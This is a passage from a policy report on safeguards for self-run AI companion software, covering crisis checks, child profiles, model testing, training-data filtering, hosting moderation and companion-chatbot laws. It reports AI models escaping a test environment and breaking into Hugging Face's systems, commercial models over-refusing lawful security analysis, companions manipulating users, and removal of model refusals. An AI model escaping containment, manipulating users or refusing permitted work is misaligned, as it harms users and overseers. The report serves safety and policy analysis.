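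None of these limits controls the tone of the messages. ClawSoul sends fewer messages when the user ignores them, but its developer advertises that the companion "gets a little sulky if you left her on read". A user who returns after a day away may feel guilty, even though the program sent only a few messages.

Limits are more reliable when the application enforces them than when they are only written in the prompt. Iris, an assistant that can message its user first, separates "guidance", which the model interprets, from "boundaries" such as quiet hours and do-not-disturb, which are hard constraints. A prompt instruction like "don't wake me" may stop working when the user switches models.

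A stop command should also work without the model. Talking over GLaDOS silences it only briefly, because the background loop can start it talking again. With a proper stop command, the application would recognise the word, silence the voice, delete anything waiting to be spoken and pause the loop until the user resumed it. If the request went to the model instead, a clingy character could argue against stopping. Speech recognition takes a moment and can fail, so a physical button is safer. GLaDOS's text interface has a menu option that turns the voice off, but a user across the room cannot easily reach it.

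### Recording signs and approval for tools

A visible sign that the microphone is on would help guests who don't know that they are talking near a companion. It would be easy to add on a computer with a screen, and a small light would work on one without. A guest on the sofa won't see the microphone icon that modern operating systems often show. dnhkng's overview mentions no recording sign for GLaDOS. A sign protects people only if the owner means well, since a controlling partner could cover the light.

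Requiring user approval for tool calls protects against planted text. In GLaDOS's published diagram, a tool call goes from the model to the program that carries it out, with no step for user approval.

If the companion asked permission for everything, people would soon agree without listening. It should be free to check the weather but have to ask before it sends a message, spends money, unlocks a door or changes a stored preference that will affect every later conversation. The application, rather than the model, should describe the action to the user, because a misled model could describe an email to a stranger as a note to a friend. A spoken "yes" is weak approval because it could come from a guest or the television, so unlocking a door should require the user to press a button.

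### Helplines for people in crisis

When a user seems to be in danger, the application can display a helpline number and a prewritten message, regardless of what the model or character card would have produced. In ClawSoul, a check for acute distress takes priority over the character, and the developer deliberately included no setting to turn it off.

Helpline numbers vary by country. Anthropic displays helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified list covering more than 170 countries. A self-run program could include such a list as a file and let the user choose a country during installation, without revealing their location to anyone. Some numbers would go out of date without automatic updates. Wrong numbers are worse than none, so the list should show the date it was last checked.

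A search for phrases such as "kill myself" takes no noticeable time but misses people who express despair indirectly. A guard model would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. False alarms, such as a response to "that meeting was murder", are easier to tolerate if a helpline number appears quietly on the screen than if the companion recites it.

### A locked profile for children

A parent may have an erotic or abusive character on a computer that a child also uses. A locked profile for the child would open with a fixed character and model, with the guard turned on and unprompted speech and web tools turned off. Anything else would require a password. Among the programs described here, SillyTavern comes closest with its password-protected accounts, but these separate users' files and do not by themselves provide child-safe settings.

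Because GLaDOS can't tell voices apart, it would have to start in the child's profile and require a password for the adult one, which adults would find tedious. ClawSoul is officially for adults only, and its code prevents users from creating characters who are minors, but that rule doesn't stop a child from using the program.

### A test for each new model

The application can detect when its model setting changes and run a short test before anyone talks to the new model. The test should use scripted conversations of several turns, because most of the failures in CompanionEval came after the first reply. The scripts could follow *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour. To test whether a chatbot encourages dependence, a simulated user first defers to it on small matters, then asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally describes a life organised around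 its advice. In control conversations, the simulated user does none of this.

A test of 20 seven-turn conversations needs 140 replies, which take about 12 minutes at five seconds each, plus time for another model to judge the results. If Qwen3-32B failed at the rate it did in CompanionEval's seven-turn conversations (58%), it would almost certainly fail at least one of the 20. MiniMax-M3, at 18%, would pass all of them about once in 60 attempts. But a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so the test can be used to reject a bad model but not to show that a model is safe.

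The test should use the owner's character card. With a remote model, it should also run at regular intervals, in case the provider has changed the model. ClawSoul's 208 automated tests check the program's code, not the model a user connects.

### Users can delete any of this

The main objection to all these safeguards is that users can remove them because the code is open. ClawSoul has no setting that turns off its crisis check, but anyone who can edit a text file can delete the check, and one person can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

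The objection is correct about people determined to misuse a companion. Someone who wants sexual role-play with a child character, or a clone of an ex-partner's voice, will remove the safeguards or choose a program without them, so developers shouldn't claim that safeguards in the application prevent such misuse.

Most people at risk from their own companion install the program and keep most of what comes with it, without trying to remove safeguards. Research on other decisions suggests that this tendency can be strong. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that when a large American company began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired a year earlier, who had to sign up. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults had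 a considerable effect on average, though the effect varied widely and two studies found the reverse.

There seem to be no comparable figures for companion software, and its users may well be less passive than new employees, since many of them enjoy changing settings. SentinelLABS found Ollama servers open to the internet and says that somebody had to change a setting to expose them. If that is right, the servers suggest that people will also abandon a safe default when it gets in their way. A guard that is wrong 50 times a day would get in the way, but quiet hours would bother hardly anyone.

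Without safe defaults, an application relies on users to protect themselves. In *When Your Voice Assistant Becomes a Persona*, Steenbergen lists a dozen ways the characters in OpenVoiceOS, an open-source voice assistant, could mislead people, including constant agreement, empty praise and encouragement of harmful plans. The list is unusually frank for a project's own blog, but Steenbergen's remedy is for users to stay sceptical and question their own reasoning, which is hard for someone who is becoming delusional or has fallen in love with the companion.

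Vulnerable users may still remove a safeguard later, when it interferes with their relationship with a companion they have grown attached to. Developers can make impulsive removal harder by delaying the change until the next morning, so that a person in despair at 2 a.m. would still see the helpline number that night. People who write dark fiction also need a way to loosen the safeguards, and an application could let them turn off its checks on violence or sex between adults while keeping the crisis check on.

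Whether a child can get past a locked profile depends on who controls the computer. A ten-year-old using a parent's machine probably can't, but a sixteen-year-old who owns the machine can install a fresh, unlocked copy of the program in a few minutes.

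## What model makers, hosting sites and app stores can do

A teenager who reinstalls a companion program to get around a locked profile has to download the program again, and it also needs a language model and a character. The companies that supply these parts include those that train models, host files for download, run models for a fee, or sell finished apps. Any of them can refuse to supply something, but most know little about how people use what they supply.

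The maker of an open-weight model can't see what anyone says to a downloaded copy. A hosting site can see the files, their descriptions and the account that uploaded them. A company that runs a remote backend sees the most, because each request includes the character card, stored facts and recent conversation. When everything runs on the user's own hardware, none of these companies sees the conversations, so they have to act before the download.

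### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A model maker can filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can use it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

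The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, because the fairly harmless documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

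A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the request, as the researchers found when they supplied the missing biology. A companion with a web search tool could therefore look up some of what its model never learned.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It therefore kept most of the ability Moonshot wanted to limit.

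Model makers can also suppress a subject during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At one billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much retraining to recover the subject as a model whose data had only been filtered. But retraining on about 2 million tokens was still enough to recover it, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original training text.

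Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store sensitive subjects in separate modules that the maker can delete. With four subjects, a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the company has not used the method in its products.

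### Making the weights resist alteration

Other methods assume that people will try to remove a model's safeguards, and aim to make the attempt fail or give a useless result.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a small model before and after an attempt to remove their refusals. Safety training that relied on refusals alone was the most fragile. The version that still refused most harmful requests was also trained on filtered text, harmful passages rewritten as lessons or warnings, and labels marking harmful material. The test used only 50 harmful requests and one method of removing refusals.

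In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give wrong answers if someone removes their refusals. With their refusals removed, seven of the eight models made a serious mistake in 51 to 90% of their answers to requests about chemical and biological hazards. People who want to make a weapon would then have to check every detail, though some answers are still correct.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have defeated several defences meant to make a model's weights hard to alter.

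### Why companion harms are harder to prevent this way

Filtering training text is better suited to preventing help with weapons than to preventing emotional manipulation. Help with a weapon requires precise facts, which appear in a small share of the text. But a model can tell a user, "If you loved me, you wouldn't see them tonight," without any special knowledge. Novels, song lyrics and advice columns are full of jealous partners, and no filter could remove them all without removing much of what people have written about love.

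Filtering has worked poorly even for cruder behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones. In other research they discuss, filtered models were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. One proposed explanation is that a model has to learn about some kinds of bad behaviour to avoid them.

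If that is right, filtering could make a companion worse. A model that had never read about controlling relationships might not recognise one when a user described it, and one that had never read about suicide might miss a hint that a user was considering it.

Retraining a filtered model to be possessive or cruel would also be easier than retraining one on dangerous biology, because such dialogue is free while the biology data is expensive to collect. Hobbyists have already published thousands of altered models for sexual or dark role-play. Making a model give wrong answers wouldn't help either. That can ruin a recipe for a poison, but a guilt trip doesn't have to be accurate to work.

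Filtering might help where the harm a companion causes depends on facts, such as methods of suicide. Sexual writing may also be distinct enough to leave out or put in a removable module, so a maker could publish one version for adult fiction and another for general use. Nobody appears to have tested this, and teenagers could still download the adult version.

Model makers probably have more influence over how their unaltered models treat people. The ten models in the CompanionEval test differed widely in how often they behaved harmfully, and at least part of that difference must come from training choices. Makers could run such a test before release and publish the result. They could also add cautionary stories about controlling relationships to the training text. The training text for Agnihotri's most resistant model included other harmful material in this cautionary form.

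Testing before release matters because a maker can't recall an open-weight model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month. They suggest giving a limited group access first, which could reveal problems while the maker can still fix them. But a trial of a few weeks would miss harms that take a year to develop.

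### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. Under Hugging Face's policy, clear violations are "subject to immediate action". The company also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories. ConductAtlas quotes it as saying "we hold consent as a core value" and reports that it can "unrank" content, which presumably makes the content harder to find without deleting it.

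None of the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes mentions removing a model's safeguards. The site hosts thousands of altered models, so the company evidently tolerates them.

Clear rules do little if nobody enforces them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports finding dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, violating the site's policy. In July 2026, the group AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing apps on Hugging Face, and seven readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to Hugging Face that cites this finding.

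Those cases involve images, not companions, but the site's moderators face the same difficulty with language models. Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to find rule-breaking models among the huge number they hold. Moderation can also be uneven. Hugging Face once removed models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Hugging Face's terms let it remove content at its sole discretion, and that clause sets out no appeal process, according to ConductAtlas.

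When a host removes models, users may upload them elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. 404 Media found that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

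This is good evidence that a ban with advance notice doesn't destroy the files. It is weaker evidence that the ban achieved nothing, because the number of copies doesn't show how many people kept using them. Users of altered language models may be even better prepared. According to the NPR report published by WXXI News, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, is working to keep the software available if hosts take altered models down.

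Hugging Face could hide altered models from ordinary searches and still let people with a link or an approved account download them. Researchers would lose little, and a teenager looking for a model to run a companion would be less likely to find an altered one. Publishers could try to avoid being hidden by dropping words such as "uncensored" from their models' names. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which might help a host recognise a renamed copy.

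Hosts have more control over apps that run on their own sites than over models that people download. If Hugging Face closes one of the image apps that AI Forensics tested, nobody can use it there, but a deleted model still works for anyone who has already downloaded it.

### Code and character cards

GitHub can read the code of every public companion application it hosts, but the code usually doesn't show which model or character people will use. Removing SillyTavern because some people connect it to an altered model would harm everyone else who uses it, and people could still get copies elsewhere. GitHub could act with more confidence against a program whose own files set up sexual role-play with child characters.

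Sites that share character cards are better able to spot harmful characters because the card states much of what the character is supposed to do. A moderator or a language model can read a card in seconds and recognise a character who urges the user to commit suicide. A site could also test new cards on several models before recommending them, because a card that seems harmless with one model may be harmful with another.

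A card's description isn't always enough to tell whether the character is harmful. A murderer in a detective story and a companion who encourages murder may have similar descriptions, and strict screening would catch both. Sites could delete only the worst cards and keep doubtful ones out of their "most popular" lists. Keeping them off those lists would matter if downloaded cards resemble the characters on hosted services, where popular ones tended to give more unsafe answers.

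The models Ollama features are likely to become some home users' first choice. Ollama could show each model's results on a companion safety test next to its size, which would help users choose without preventing any download.

### Companies that run the model

A remote provider can inspect each request, filter the reply and close the account. Mistral, a French AI company, says in its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that it may monitor use of its products "through automated means".

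Providers can also notice patterns that no single message reveals. In October 2025, OpenAI blocked accounts using ChatGPT for hacking and scams (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks*, 2025). ChatGPT had refused one group's direct requests for malicious software, so the group asked for harmless-looking pieces and put them together. OpenAI saw the same operator return to the same code in several conversations.

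A companion could gradually turn its user against friends and family through remarks that may each seem harmless alone. To look for this pattern, a provider would have to analyse months of intimate conversation, which many people who install their own companion want to avoid. Closing the account could also hurt the user, who might suddenly lose a companion they depend on.

A router such as OpenRouter could refuse a request before forwarding it, or remove a model for all its customers at once. But users can easily switch to another service, including one that doesn't censor replies. Strict filters may also push people towards running an altered model at home, where no provider can see their conversations.

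Filters also block lawful work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so the company used open models on its own computers, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A novelist or a crisis counsellor could face similar refusals.

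### App stores and payment firms

Apple and Google can refuse to list a companion app, demand changes or give it an adult rating. This matters most for children, who are more likely to install a phone app than to set up a model on a computer. But a rating does little if the app never asks the user's age, and Brigham and colleagues found that some adult-rated companion apps don't ask.

App stores have less power over programs people run themselves. SillyTavern and GLaDOS users get the software from GitHub, and AIRI has a version that runs in a phone's browser. If an app store refused to list a packaged copy, that would mainly stop people who were unwilling to look elsewhere.

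Civitai's ban shows that the threat of losing payment services can quickly change a site's rules. The same threat could work on a hosted role-play service with paying subscribers, but it can't stop volunteers who give their software away. A cautious payment firm may also cut off businesses that sell lawful erotic fiction to adults.

| Who acts, and how | Who is affected | Cost to lawful users | How people could avoid it |
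|---|---|---|---|
| Model makers filter training data | Everyone who uses the model, but only for the filtered subjects | The model knows less about useful subjects such as biology | Supply the information in the request, retrain the model or use another one |
| Model makers train weights to resist alteration | People who want an altered copy | Small if the unaltered model behaves normally; researchers lose a tool | Defeat the defence, or use an older model |
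| Model hosts delist or delete models | People who search that site | Researchers and novelists have more trouble finding altered models | Download a copy elsewhere |
| Code hosts remove applications | People who have not yet installed the program | High if most users are harmless | Use another copy of the code |
| Character sites delist or delete cards | People who browse that site | Writers of dark fiction lose readers | Save or share the text file |
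| Remote providers and routers filter requests or ban accounts | All their customers | Mistaken refusals and less privacy | Switch provider or run a model at home |
| App stores refuse or rate apps | Mostly phone users | Adults lose a convenient way to install them | Use a browser or a computer |
| Payment firms withdraw service | Businesses that charge money | Lawful adult services may close | Use free software |

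Most of these obstacles are minor for someone determined to misuse a companion, but they could still help protect a curious fourteen-year-old or a lonely adult who installs whatever appears first.

### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter defending open-weight models, while US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land reports that 77 organisations signed at first, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 235 by 2 August. Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama all signed, so some of the companies that would have to enforce restrictions have publicly opposed broad ones.

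The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that more people can find faults in an open model and develop safeguards for it. They concede that developers lose control of the weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Open-weight models have helped researchers study companions and build safeguards for them. Liao and colleagues built CompanionGuard by retraining an open-weight guard model from Meta, and Kirk and colleagues could vary a chatbot's warmth precisely because they had the weights of Llama 3.1. Outside researchers could not have done either with a model available only through a company's website.

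The letter's argument about cybersecurity is less relevant to companions. Its signatories want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', but having another powerful model doesn't help a person with a manipulative companion.

A ban on Chinese models would also be a poor way to protect companion users, because it would treat safer and more harmful models alike. All five open-weight models in the CompanionEval test came from Chinese companies. One was among the three safest of the ten models, and another had the highest rate of harmful conversations.

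Others object to restriction on principle. The Next Web argues that restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that the techniques for filtering out dangerous knowledge could also suppress information that a government dislikes. Filtering a public dataset may affect every developer who later trains on it, without their knowledge. This is a serious objection to secret filtering, but a much weaker one to a hosting site that publishes its rules and keeps a character that encourages suicide off its front page.

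Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that chip makers profit when there are more models to run, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models. OpenAI still signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. In the post, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

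As it stands, the proposal would do little for companion users. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, which would probably include many that fit on a home computer. An alignment test might reveal that a larger model manipulates people, but only if the testers gave it a character to play and talked to it for long enough.

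## Which laws apply and what further rules could do

Mandatory testing is still only a proposal. Existing companion laws mostly bind whoever operates or provides a companion, and that party is hard to identify when the program, the model and the character come from unrelated people.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl installs a volunteer-made companion on her own computer. She connects it to a model with its safeguards removed, which somebody had uploaded under a made-up name, and adds a character card from a sharing site. For two months the companion tells her that her friends don't care about her. One night it encourages her to hurt herself, and she ends up in hospital. Besides her parents, those who might have owed her a duty are the companion's maintainers, the original model's maker, the uploader, the sites that hosted the files and the card's author.

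No court appears to have applied a companion law to self-run software, so the main guide is the wording of the statutes.

### California: who is the operator?

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in the state. The definition does not require the operator to charge money, form a company or run a server.

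Under that wording, volunteers who publish a companion application on GitHub might be operators. Their best defence is that the application contains no language model, so it can't respond to anyone until the user adds one. The model's uploader can argue that a model file has no character or memory of its own, and it was the girl who put the parts together.

The volunteers' defence looks fairly strong, because the duties in SB 243 suit a running service. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for suicidal users that includes referrals to a helpline. Volunteers could build that protocol into the program and publish the details. But from July 2027 an operator must also report how many referrals it made in the previous year, and volunteers could count referrals only if the program sent reports from people's homes.

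If a court did treat the maintainers as operators, and they had included no protocol, the girl could sue for the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, but she would have to show that the violation injured her. SB 243 also requires break reminders every three hours for minors, but only when the operator knows the user is a minor, and the volunteers knew nothing about her.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law drops the word "platform" and defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) exempts certain educational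 and workplace chatbots but not free or open-source software.

Operators must find out users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. By default, a child's companion has no lasting memory of earlier conversations and sends no push notifications. Sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from flattering a child excessively, expressing romantic interest or discouraging breaks.

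Volunteers could write most of those defaults into an application. They would find it harder to do the risk assessment, which an operator must complete before releasing a companion or materially changing one. They would not need independent audits until 2032, because operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until then, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

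The definition is also broad enough to cover people it was probably not meant for. If the girl's older brother had set up the companion for her, he would have met the definition by making a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. But a prosecutor seems unlikely to demand a risk assessment from him.

SB 1119 also leaves a six-month gap. It removes SB 243's special duties towards minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't begin until 1 July. Between those dates, a hosted service in California will have fewer companion-specific duties towards a child than it has now.

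### New York and the other states

According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, applies only to systems designed to remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Unlike New York's definition of a companion, California's doesn't mention unprompted speech.

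The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* sorts such definitions into three types, based on what a system can do, how it behaves, or what its makers intended. The table gives the likely answers for three self-run programs.

| Type of definition | Open-LLM-VTuber | GLaDOS | SillyTavern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (California): can it meet social needs? | Yes, with a suitable model | Yes, with a suitable model | Yes, with a suitable model |
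| Behaviour (New York, 2025): does it remember, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters? | Only if the user turns on memory and unprompted speech | Probably, if its background loop is running | Only with certain extensions |
| Intent (the proposed federal GUARD Act): did its makers design it to simulate companionship? | Yes; its developers offer a "virtual girlfriend" | Unclear; it imitates a sarcastic game character and runs household devices | Unclear; it is a general tool for role-play |

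The safeguard-removed model would probably fall outside all three if a court looked at the file alone, although it wrote every harmful sentence.

New York's second law avoids the problem of defining a companion by covering almost every chatbot. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Operators may not provide "unsafe" features unless they have checked that the user is an adult, and the user's own claim is not enough.

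The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) classes flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's feelings as unsafe features. A companion also may not use anything personal that the user said more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If the girl mentioned an exam on Monday, a companion that asked on Tuesday whether she still felt nervous would break two of these rules.

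The memory rule could backfire. If a user talked about suicide on Monday, the companion could not use that on Tuesday to respond more carefully. California's law makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's does not. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which might soften the rule.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An unpaid maintainer can't afford a lawyer to work out the difference between friendliness and flattery.

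Most other states' companion laws would not yet apply to a girl harmed in December 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 states with such laws, of which only New York, California and Hawaii had theirs in effect. The other nine laws take effect in 2027. Oregon's will let people sue for $1,000 per violation from January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

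MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all of these laws require crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to AI. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. A timer could easily deliver these reminders, but the girl already knew she was talking to software because she had installed it.

New Hampshire instead prohibited harmful communications themselves. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, its law forbids certain online operators from communicating with the intent to encourage a child to "imminently engage in" acts such as self-harm. The companion encouraged the girl, but its maintainers did not intend it to. The law would more naturally apply to whoever wrote a character card to promote suicide, if that person counted as an operator.

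### Suing without a companion law

The girl could also bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

American product liability generally applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, so it usually doesn't cover volunteers who give away code. Negligence can apply to anyone, but the girl would have to show that the maintainers owed her a duty and that their carelessness caused the harm. The maintainers would answer that a stranger removed the model's safeguards and that she chose to use it. Their licences also disclaim liability, though a court might not enforce the disclaimer against a child.

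The hosting sites would probably rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of what others upload. The law doesn't protect the uploader, but a court order to identify that person might reveal only a disposable email address in another country.

Suing a company is far more promising than suing a hobbyist. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, according to Boston 25 News. If OpenAI loses, it can pay damages and change its product for everyone, which a hobbyist could not do.

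### Age signals from the operating system

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It could tell an application that its user is a child without anyone uploading an identity document:

1. During account setup, the operating system asks a parent or other adult for the birth date or age of the device's main user.
2. It converts this into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult.
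3. When someone downloads and launches an application, its developer must request the bracket, which the law calls a signal.
4. A developer who receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it.

By July 2027, devices set up before that year need only offer a way to enter an age. Nobody has to prove the age, so the system depends on parents entering it honestly.

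Linux developers feared that the law would apply to them, and an amendment, AB 1856, addressed this in September 2026. Its definition of an operating system provider excludes anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets others copy, share and modify it (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026). CyberInsider (2026) concludes that free systems such as Debian and Ubuntu will probably be exempt, but that it is unclear whether mixed systems such as Valve's SteamOS will be.

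The exemption covers operating systems but, as written, not application developers. A developer is someone who owns an application in an app store or controls its hosting there, and the definition of an app store is broad enough that it might include GitHub. Maintainers of a companion may therefore have to request the signal even though Linux distributors don't have to send one.

The age check would depend on how the girl's computer was set up. If her parents had created a Windows account with her real age, the companion could receive a signal that she was 13 to 15 and open in a locked child's profile. If she had installed Linux, it would receive no age signal, and if she used her father's account, it would receive an adult one. She could also delete the check from the code.

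It is also unclear whether maintainers "receive" an age signal that never leaves the user's computer. If a court decided that they did, the law would treat them as knowing children's ages even though they had never seen the data. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting an application act on the signal locally without attributing any knowledge to its developers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, considers the law unconstitutional even after the amendment because it expects young people to lose access to lawful speech (EFF, 2026). The law requires developers to use the signal to comply with other laws, some of which restrict what children may see, though it doesn't itself order developers to block anything.

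### European rules and free software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of its requirements. The exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, which bans certain manipulative practices, or Article 50, which requires disclosure.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition applies even if nobody intended this effect, so good intentions would not necessarily protect the maintainers. A stronger argument is that they never placed the program on the market, because the Act defines that as a commercial activity and they gave the program away as a hobby. This argument might still fail, because the Act also applies to "putting into service", which includes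 supplying a system for its first use.

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It was obvious to the girl, but it might not be to a visitor who heard a cloned human voice through a bedroom door.

The Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models probably would not apply to the uploader. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider roughly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

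The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, both of which would help the girl. But it excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

That exclusion ends when a business gets involved. If a company had sold her a small computer with the same companion installed, the company could be liable for a defect in the volunteers' code, though the volunteers would not be. Supplying software in exchange for payment, or for personal data that is used commercially, can also count as commercial. AIRI's partnerships with companies might raise the question of whether its software is supplied commercially.

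### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates online services, so it does not cover a program that runs on the girl's own computer and connects to nobody. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the Act was "not created to cover AI systems". Ofcom, the regulator, may have authority over encouraging a child to self-harm, but designing a companion to be sycophantic or addictive is not illegal. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. By June, it was also considering age limits and curbs on addictive design, according to the Bureau.

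The Act may do more about the sharing site. Websites where users can see what others upload must assess the risk to children and keep them from seeing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. A card for a character who urges the user to commit suicide could count as such content. Keeping the card from children would help those who visit the site later, but the girl's copy would still work.

Australia goes further. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to check a user's age before allowing sexually explicit conversations or ones that encourage self-harm. These codes too are written for services, but since December 2024 an Australian industry standard has also covered sites that distribute AI models. In November 2025 the regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns. The new terms require uploaders to take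 steps to limit the use of their models for child sexual abuse material. The standard is aimed at the worst illegal content, so a model changed only so that it no longer refuses requests about self-harm would probably not breach it.

China's rules on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, apply to anyone who provides such services to the public in mainland China. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to pause after two hours and to have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide, which nobody could do in the girl's conversation. The rules may also have led people to software like hers, since some users who lost their companions tried to rebuild them at home.

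### Sexual material depicting children

Unlike the other laws, laws on sexual material involving children can apply directly to the user. What they cover depends on whether the material is a picture or text and whether it involves a real child.

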